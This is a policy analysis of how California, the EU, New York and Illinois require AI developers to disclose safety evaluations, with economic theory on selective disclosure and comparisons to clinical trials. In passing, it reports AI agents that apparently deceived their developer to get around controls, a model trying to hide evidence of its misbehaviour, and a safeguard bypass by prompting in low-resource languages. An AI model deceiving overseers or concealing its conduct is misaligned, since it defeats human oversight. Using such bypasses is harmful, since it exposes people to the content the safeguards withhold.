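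The law requires only summaries. A company can comply without giving the number of attempts, the token budget or even a score, so it can withhold most of the information needed to interpret a result. The law also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. The definition may therefore exclude a model that makes human hackers far more effective but acts under their direction.

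Companies may redact a report to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban may be the law's best protection against selective reporting, because leaving out bad results can make a summary misleading.

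Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them. The legislature said such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason weakens as a summary ages, but the exemption has no end date.

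Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. It does not cover the discovery that a model has a dangerous capability.

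Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The unpublished US framework for reviewing models involves nondisclosure requirements. A company whose federal contract forbade it to reveal a finding might argue that California could not make it publish that finding. Outsiders can't assess whether this could happen without seeing the terms.

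### The European Union's confidential report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the relevant guidance assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

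That guidance is the safety chapter of a Code of Practice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. A company that doesn't sign the code can show in another way that it meets its legal duties.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to write a Model Report before putting a model on the EU market. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each relevant evaluation, the company must explain the tasks, the scoring and how it tried to get the model's best performance. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. The company must also explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. Together, this information is close to a complete evaluation result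 as defined in the first section.

The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company may redact only what national security laws require. This exception could matter for American developers because the US government is building a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. If the government classified a finding about a model, the developer might have to remove it from its European report.

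The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company can send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must provide an interim report that justifies the release and describes any material changes in the wider risks, but doesn't have to include the evaluation results. The regulator could therefore wait three weeks for those results, about as long as the public waited for Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card.

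The public gets much less information. Signatories publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when this is needed to reduce risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains while applying the law.

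The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, get access to a model or order a recall, and Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, into compliance. The confidentiality rules also apply to what companies tell the Commission in response to its demands, so enforcement could inform the Commission but not the public.

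### What New York will add

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. Late amendments brought it closer to California's law (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds, requires the same public reports and permits the same redactions as California's law.

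New York requires incident reports sooner than California does, within 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive these reports, along with summaries of risks from internal use. Developers must submit the summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, whereas California lets developers choose their own. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation.

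The public will be able to read the frameworks, the transparency reports and a list of the large developers registered with the state. The internal-use summaries and incident reports are meant to stay confidential, but the exemption for the summaries appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to summaries submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. Someone could request the summaries and argue that the exemption doesn't cover them, although a court might read it as lawmakers evidently intended.

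The new office can also consider further publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to make companies publish more than summaries without new legislation.

### Audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

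The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published reports. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then writes a report on whether the company substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. The company can't block publication altogether, whereas Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review of its risk report.

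The auditor checks compliance, not the results, and could confirm that a company ran every test it promised in its framework without judging whether the tests were any good. The state also receives only the redacted report. The law exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from records requests, but the audit provisions don't require the developer to provide one.

Illinois otherwise resembles New York, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the same maximum penalties. It also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make companies easier to compare. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists registration with the state and the whistleblower rules among the duties that begin in 2027, while the frameworks and audits begin in 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own, but this may not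 matter much because companies will already have to produce similar reports in California and New York.

### The four regimes compared

The EU column describes companies that follow the Code. Its incident deadlines come from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| | California | European Union | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers using over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties limited to those with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | As in California | As in California |
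| What the public gets | Framework and summaries of risk assessments and results | High-level summaries, when needed to reduce risks | As in California, plus a list of large developers | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report |
| What only an authority gets | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Full Model Report and incident reports | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Internal-use summaries and incident reports |
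| When results are due | At or before deployment | By market release, or up to 15 business days later | At or before deployment | At or before deployment |
| When incident reports are due | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | In the Model Report, only what national security laws require | As in California | As in California |
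| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### One finding under all four laws

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, is a large company that has signed the EU Code. On March 1, 2028, its testers find that a new model, which its staff are already using, can shut down power stations without human help. Nobody is hurt and the model doesn't escape, so there is no incident to report. Larkfield releases the model in the United States and Europe on June 1.

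| Date (2028) | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Larkfield's testers and managers | The full finding |
| Between early March and the end of May | Authorities in the three states | A summary of the risk from internal use |
| June 1 | The public | A summary of the result, possibly redacted |
| June 1, or about June 22 if late | The EU's AI Office | The results, methods and samples |
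| Within 30 days of Larkfield receiving its next audit report | The public | Whether Larkfield followed the Illinois rules |

The second row depends on the reporting schedule. If Larkfield's next summary is due on March 31, the states will receive it within a month. If Larkfield sent one on February 29, they may wait almost until release for the next one. The summary also covers only assessments of risk from internal use. If Larkfield's testers considered only what customers might do with the model, the company might have nothing to send, although its framework must also explain how it assesses risks from internal use.

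The public learns of the capability after 92 days and may never get the details. Larkfield could shorten the summary to one sentence saying that the model had crossed the company's threshold for hacking and that the company had added safeguards. It could also redact part of that sentence on public safety grounds, but would then have to describe the redaction.

If Larkfield gave the model to thirty banks on April 1, that would count as deployment, and the state reports would be due two months earlier. If Larkfield instead decided the model was too dangerous to release to anyone, the public reports would never come due. The state authorities would still get their summaries, so they could know about a capability that neither the public nor the AI Office had heard of. New York and Illinois could mention such a case in general terms in their annual reports, which may include other information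 relevant to safety. California's annual report from the Office of Emergency Services covers only incidents.

### Employees who want to speak

A Larkfield employee could tell the authorities sooner. California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The company can't forbid this by contract. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

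These rules don't protect an employee who tells a journalist, and reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests. Beginning in 2027, the attorney general will produce an annual report that pools the cases and omits names.

Illinois has similar protections for the same kind of employee. It also changed its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI act in good faith, without specifying whom the employee must tell. That might cover a disclosure to the press, but no court has decided this yet. Larkfield's finding would not be a violation in itself. The confidentiality exemption for whistleblowers' reports mistakenly cites Section 30 of the act instead of Section 20, which contains the protections.

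New York lawmakers removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before it passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The EU Code lists not retaliating against people who inform the authorities as one of several examples of a healthy "risk culture", which is weaker than banning retaliation.

### Compliance in 2026

The cards for the main 2026 releases (Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and two of Google's Flash models) all appeared by launch day, which is consistent with SB 53. The law may not be the reason, because Google had already published the Gemini 3 Pro card on release day, after Newsom signed the law but before it took effect. OpenAI also did more than SB 53 required when it warned on August 7 that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level, because the law required no public disclosure until deployment.

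The ban on misleading statements is harder to apply. METR found that Anthropic had misreported a staff survey in its February report on catastrophic risk. Such an error breaks the law only if it is material and not a reasonable mistake made in good faith. METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion, which makes a violation less likely.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, as the year's break-ins show. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach probably didn't violate the law's 15-day deadline, because no one reported deaths, injuries or damage close to a billion dollars. The deadline also applies to reports to California, so a company could meet it without telling the victim.

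The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. If OpenAI's agents used deception to get around the company's controls, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it. The law excludes behavior that a test was designed to elicit, but this test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. It is similarly unclear whether OpenAI had to report GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to hide evidence of misbehavior.

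OpenAI may have reported both matters to California, but the public can't find out by requesting the reports. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due in 2027 and will leave out company names, but there are so few large developers that readers may be able to guess which one an unusual incident involved.

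## How government confidentiality and commercial secrecy differ in incentives and accountability

Unless the new disclosure laws require otherwise, a company that tests its own AI model can usually keep the result to itself without giving a reason, while a government agency usually needs a legal reason to refuse a request for its records. But a company can lose customers by staying silent, a risk agencies don't face. An economic theory of when this risk leads companies to disclose also helps explain why AI companies often don't.

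### Why silence can look like bad news

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyzed a salesman who can hide facts about his product but cannot lie. If disclosure is free and buyers can tell when he is hiding something, they assume the worst, so his best strategy is to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year. Economists call this *unraveling*.

Suppose the quality of companies' models is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its model's quality, can prove it for free, and wants buyers to think as highly of the model as possible. At first, only companies with models above 80 publish their results. Buyers assume each remaining model is a 40, the average of the unpublished group, so companies with models between 40 and 80 do better by publishing. Once they do, the average for unpublished models falls to 20, and companies with models above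 20 publish. This continues until only a company with a model at 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure stops the process partway. The cost might be the expense of proving the result or the damage from what rivals learn. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition for the threshold *T*, the quality at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. With a cost *c*,

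*T* − *c* = the average quality of companies below *T*

When quality is spread evenly from 0, that average is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. If publishing costs 15, companies below 30 stay silent. Buyers value each of these companies at 15, which is also what a company at 30 would have left after paying that cost.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information that would not affect their company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have any information. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half of 200 companies have no result and can't prove it. Those 100 companies have an average quality of 50. Of the other 100, the *T* companies below the threshold stay silent, with an average quality of *T*/2. The threshold equals the average quality of all the silent companies:

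*T* = (100 × 50 + *T* × *T*/2) / (100 + *T*)

The solution is about 41. Companies with results below 41 hide among those with no results, and buyers can't tell them apart.

The two obstacles can also occur together. The last row of this table covers that case, using a formula from *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026).

| Cost of disclosure | Companies with no result | Those with results stay silent below |
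|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 15 | None | 30 |
| 0 | One in ten | 24 |
| 0 | Half | 41 |
| 15 | Half | 57 |

The third and fourth rows suggest requiring companies to announce each major test when it begins. Fewer companies could then pretend to have no result when they had a bad one, so the threshold would fall. Announcements would not reduce the cost of disclosure.

### Why AI departs from the model

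In these models everyone prefers a higher number. With AI, the same result can attract customers and alarm regulators. An AI system that is excellent at finding software flaws is valuable to a security company, but officials may decide it is too dangerous to release.

*Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer that comes closer to this situation. A company faces investors, who like high quality, and an opponent, who harms the company if they believe its quality is above a certain level. Suppose regulators are the opponent, they act at 60 or above, and their restrictions lose the company 45 points. Suppose also that disclosure is free and every company has a result. In one equilibrium, companies stay silent about results from 0 to about 41 and from 60 to about 86.

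A company at 70 would have only 25 points left after the restrictions, so it stays silent, because buyers value silent companies at about 41. A company at 90 would have 45 left, so it publishes. A company at 50 publishes because its result is better than 41 and alarms nobody. The regulators also estimate silent companies at 41, so they don't act against them. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict which one will occur. Suijs proves that adding even a small fixed cost of disclosure rules out full disclosure.

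Silence about an AI model could therefore mean that it is weak or that it is alarmingly strong. The highest results may come out anyway, as they did when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. But these two cases are weak evidence for the theory, because we wouldn't know about alarming results that companies kept secret. Companies can also publish a coding score for customers and withhold the hacking score, an option the theory leaves out.

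Unraveling also requires that companies can prove their results, which OpenAI could not do for o3's first FrontierMath score. Buyers must also be suspicious when a company reports no result. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which senders disclosed good information and withheld bad. Many receivers were not skeptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. People choosing an AI product rarely get such feedback, because withheld results may never come out.

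Often only the company knows the cost of disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues estimated their model from managers' earnings forecasts and found that the cost was high on average and varied widely. The forecasts also included a lot of bad news, which the simpler models can't explain. Smith suggests that managers may disclose bad news to earn a reputation for honesty or to avoid lawsuits. For AI, outsiders often can't tell whether a company is silent because publishing would help hackers or because its model did badly.

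Studies of AI disclosure also find selective reporting. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI markets, notes that companies can choose what to include in voluntary model cards and benchmark reports. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined the fact sheets that AI vendors fill in for local governments. It advises officials not to use the fact sheets as the basis for rigorous technical evaluation, because vendors often complete them in a way that doesn't support it.

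### What a company gains and loses by publishing

A high score on a useful task helps sales, and a detailed system card can reassure a business customer. But customers who want to know whether a model can write software may not care about its score on a biology test, so companies have less commercial reason to publish safety results.

The effect on rivals depends on what they learn. According to Smith, good news about a company, such as evidence of high demand for a product, tends to encourage its competitors if it also applies to them. News of an advantage that others can't copy may discourage them. An AI result can be either kind of news. OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a rumor that someone else had solved a prize problem, so even a vague report that something is possible can prompt a competitor to act.

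Liability gives a company reasons both to publish and to stay silent. Someone harmed by the model could use a published warning as evidence that the company knew about the danger. If the company said nothing, the same person could argue that it failed to warn customers, and internal documents might prove that it knew. Lawyers who worry mostly about a published warning being used as evidence will recommend saying less, or not writing the result down at all.

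An alarming result can also lead to regulation. The US government suspended access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, two months after the company publicized an earlier model's hacking ability. No published evidence shows that the publicity caused the suspension, but other companies could reasonably worry that it did. But publishing results can also prevent regulation if lawmakers conclude that companies are already open enough.

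Finally, Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on access for evaluators that sharing internal test methods and results helps outsiders check a company's claims, but adds to the company's workload and security risks. A company that puts security first may share only a high-level description.

### What a government tester gains and loses by publishing

A tester without legal powers needs the company's cooperation and could lose access to the next model if its report is harsh. It also has to consider security, since hackers might learn of a weakness from its findings before the developer fixes it.

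A report might embarrass the government politically by revealing that the agency missed a danger, that a company the government favors has a weak product, or that officials approved a release against their testers' advice. Executive Order 13526, which sets the US rules for classifying information, forbids officials from classifying something to prevent embarrassment or hide a violation of the law. No similar rule stops a company from withholding a result because it is embarrassing.

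The main benefit of publishing is public trust. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that government testing is meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If the public can't see that opinion or learn how testers reached it, people who already worried about the model have no new reason to trust it. A secret approval may even reduce trust, because people can suspect the company got it through political connections.

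Officials who publish a finding feel the bad consequences sooner and more personally than the good ones. If hackers use the finding, the official who approved its publication is easy to identify. But if a hospital is attacked because officials withheld a finding, its staff may never learn that the finding existed. Even honest officials are therefore likely to withhold too much.

Governments also face little of the pressure that produces unraveling. After the US testing center reportedly stopped publishing its assessments, people could no longer infer anything about a model, good or bad, from the center's silence. Citizens can't switch government testers the way customers can switch products, so pressure on a government has to come mainly from laws, elections and public criticism.

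### Do results help attackers?

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The forum post *types of information hazards* lists Bostrom's categories, which help sort the parts of an evaluation result. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or, in an AI test, a working attack that the model wrote. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details, such as the news that a new kind of attack is possible. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something people could already have known.

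This reason justifies secrecy only if the information is useful to an attacker, the attacker doesn't already have it, and the harm of disclosure outweighs the benefit of warning everyone else. Working attacks on unfixed software often meet all three conditions, and methods of getting dangerous abilities out of a model may meet them too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on dangerous capabilities as a matter of mutual interest but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous ones could be sensitive to share.

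A score usually fails the second or third condition. Skilled attackers can test a public model themselves, and they can't use one that isn't public unless they steal it, though a high score might tempt them to try. A score may save a less skilled attacker the trouble of comparing public models, but defenders can also use it to judge how urgently to prepare.

Removing the details doesn't always make a finding safe. In NIST's 2024 exercise, testers got around Llama's safeguards by asking in languages such as Telugu and Marathi. Anyone who reads even a one-sentence summary of that finding knows how to repeat it. In such cases it makes more sense to delay publication while the developer fixes the problem. But the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so the delay should have a limit.

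### Do published tests lose their value?

It makes sense to keep a test's questions and answers secret, since developers might train on them. Classifying a government test of hacking ability also keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect, as Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

The same reason could apply to the threshold that triggers a government review, because a developer that knows the threshold might adjust its model to score just below it. But Hickok expects participating companies to learn how their own models score. If they also learn which models the government counts as covered, they could estimate the threshold after a few tests. Secrecy would then mainly keep the threshold from the public and smaller developers, who have less opportunity to game the test. The Cato Institute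 argues that the government should publish the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria, and restrict only specific information that could help an attacker.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find, as it did with FrontierMath. A tester can reduce this problem by letting a few independent experts inspect the questions.

### Does confidentiality secure candor and access?

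Confidentiality is most needed when both *access* (a company handing over its model and documents) and *candor* (its staff answering questions frankly) are voluntary. A company that expects every internal document to become public may refuse to share any.

METR kept its access to Anthropic and OpenAI after publishing awkward findings about both, which suggests that companies will tolerate some criticism. But both companies chose to cooperate, and a more reluctant one might react differently.

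In some other industries, inspectors can get access without promising to keep their findings secret. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that on-site inspection is common in nuclear power and banking. US nuclear regulators publish most of their safety inspection reports, while bank supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run. Both can insist on access by law, so confidentiality in these industries is a policy choice, and the case for it depends on the harm that publication would do.

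### Which parts each reason covers

| Reason | Parts it can cover | Parts it usually doesn't cover | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results help attackers | Working attacks, prompts, elicitation methods, unfixed flaws | Score, model version, test date, token budget | When developers have fixed the weakness or the method is widely known |
| Published tests lose their value | Questions, answers, some grading rules | Score, test conditions, number of attempts, who has seen the questions | When the tester retires the test |
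| Confidentiality secures candor and access | Company documents, training methods, interviews with staff | The tester's own verdict, the terms of the test, who paid for it | On a date both sides agreed in advance |

None of these reasons normally justifies hiding that a test took place. The main exception is an unreleased model whose existence is a commercial secret, and that exception ends when the company announces the model.

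An organization can use even a good reason for secrecy to hide other things if nobody checks how it applies that reason. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee complete a signed form for each restriction. The form would describe who could misuse the information, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, how much to disclose, and when to reconsider. A public log would list the kind of material withheld, the review date, and the committee members who signed. Outsiders could object that a restriction was too broad, that the committee was not independent, or that the review was overdue. This would work for both governments and companies, although a committee of a company's own employees would face the same commercial pressures as the company.

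### Who can challenge a decision to withhold

| Who withholds | Means of challenge | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Courts | Order an agency to release records | Judges often defer to officials on national security |
| Government | Legislatures | Demand documents, question officials and hear evidence in private | The majority may not want to embarrass its own government |
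| Government | Auditors | Examine how an agency works and report to the legislature | They may have to keep classified findings secret |
| Government | Records requests | Let anyone ask for a document without giving a reason | Exemptions are broad, and the requester must know what to ask for |
| Company | Investors | Question managers, sell shares or sue over misleading statements | They may profit from the secrecy |
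| Company | Regulators | Demand results where the law allows | They often have to keep the results confidential |
| Company | Litigation | Force a company to hand over internal documents | Someone needs a legal claim, and a judge may seal the documents |
| Company | Whistleblowers | Reveal a test that outsiders didn't know about | Legal protection may not cover talking to the press |
| Company | Rivals | Test a released model and publish a different result | They can't test an internal model, and they have an interest in the outcome |

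Anyone can file a records request, including people with no money and no connection to the product. Investors and rivals pursue their own interests, which may not match the public's, but private parties can act faster. Developers and users noticed Meta's special version of Llama 4 within days, while a lawsuit over government records can take months or years.

Hickok criticizes Executive Order 14409, which created the US government's classified testing process, because it does not require unclassified summaries to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Hickok also says the order leaves no way to obtain the results through records requests. Anyone can still file a request, but agencies can withhold properly classified results. Regular summaries would tell Congress which tests exist, which it needs to know before it can demand the right documents.

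When US officials classify a document, they normally set a date or event for its declassification, although it may be decades away. A trade secret, by contrast, can last as long as its owner keeps it secret. A company can stay silent about its own test without trade secret law, which it needs mainly to stop employees, contractors and competitors from using or revealing what they know.

### When a company gives results to a government in confidence

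Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, finds that its unreleased model can break into the software that runs power stations. It gives the result to a government agency in confidence, and the agency confirms it with its own test. When a journalist asks for the result, the agency refuses, saying it contains Larkfield's confidential information, and Larkfield says it can't discuss government testing. Both refusals may be lawful, but they leave the journalist with no one else to ask.

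An agency's promise of secrecy can strengthen the legal protection for information a company gives it. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential under the Freedom of Information Act at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government gave an assurance of privacy. An agency that promises secrecy to every company can therefore more easily refuse later requests for the information.

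However, this protection doesn't cover the agency's own score and verdict unless publishing them would reveal what Larkfield supplied. If the score and verdict aren't classified, the agency could keep the company's documents secret and still publish the model's name, the test date and the agency's conclusion.

Sharing results in confidence can do a lot of good. The agency could warn power companies privately, months before Larkfield would be willing to tell the public. If Larkfield would otherwise tell nobody, even a secret report is an improvement. But the arrangement also weakens the usual checks. Competitors can't test the model, investors may not know about the finding, and the agency may use Larkfield's confidentiality to hide its own mistakes.

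It can also give officials influence over the company. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's statement that the government asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026. About two weeks later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. So the public learned of the request and the approval, but not which test results, if any, persuaded officials in either case.

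The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warns that officials could secretly favor a political ally or demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. Its hypothetical example is the Republican National Committee getting early access to a model before an election while the Democratic National Committee does not. The article doesn't show that this has happened. It recommends mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override whenever the government restricts a model.

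The Cato Institute raises a different concern, that it is unclear whether a company would remain liable for damage if it had made a false safety claim and still got the government's approval. The company could argue that it had relied on the government's judgment, and people harmed by the model would have trouble rebutting this without seeing what the government had tested.

### What clinical trials show about mandatory reporting

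Drug companies also run tests whose results can help or hurt sales, and US law requires them to report many of the results publicly. The main deadline is set by 42 CFR Part 11, a rule that implements a 2007 law. *PRIME* (2026), a paper on AI agents that uses the rule as a test case, reports that results are due 365 days after primary completion for many trials of drugs and devices that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. Primary completion is roughly when researchers collect the last data for the trial's main question.

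The deadline for reporting clinical trial results runs from the trial, while the main public deadlines in the AI laws run from deployment. A similar rule for AI would cover a model that a company used internally and never released. Companies must also register these clinical trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Outsiders can then see that a trial took place and ask for missing results, so a company can't easily pretend it has none to report.

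The FDAAA TrialsTracker, an independent website, uses the registry to label trials as reported, reported late, overdue or ongoing. PRIME notes that these labels are not legal rulings. Still, they let journalists and patients find missing results without waiting for a regulator. A similar tracker could work for AI tests if companies had to register them.

Compliance has been poor, however. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2019) cites a study of trials registered from 2008 to 2012, in which 13.4 percent had reported their results on time and 38.3 percent had reported them at all. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) cites research from 2021 in which roughly 60 percent of trials failed to report required data by their deadline. That implies about 40 percent reported on time, but the studies may have counted different sets of trials, so the improvement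 is uncertain.

The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, so after 100 days a fine could reach $1 million, the maximum for a violation of California's AI law. But the 2019 paper describes enforcement as missing, and suggests that many researchers weren't hiding anything but hadn't taken the time to complete a long reporting process. AI companies have less of an excuse because they have more money and fewer major models to report on. A short standard form would still make it easier to tell whether a company is hiding a result or is behind on its paperwork.

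Even imperfect rules may have changed what researchers report. *How does ClinicalTrials.gov Impact Company Innovation?* (2024) cites a study that found more negative results reported after the registry appeared. Other changes in medicine at the time might explain part of the increase, but we would expect one if researchers could no longer omit negative results unnoticed.

Some features of the clinical trial reporting system would not transfer well to AI. A delay of 365 days is too long when Google can release four models in 106 days. A clinical trial also has a written plan and a clear end, whereas developers test their models constantly during training. Requiring them to register every run would make the important results hard to find, so a rule could cover only final tests for dangerous capabilities and any test whose score the company advertises. The rule would also need an exception for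 details that could help attackers, since drug trials raise that problem less often.

Mandatory reporting can also encourage companies to manipulate what they measure. *When Life Gives You AI* cites research finding that public report cards in health care influenced patients' choices but gave providers a reason to avoid patients likely to do badly. An AI developer could similarly choose easier tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) suggests using simulations to study whether forced disclosure of capabilities reduces gaming. Until there is better evidence, it would be safer to have someone other than the developer choose at least some of the tests.
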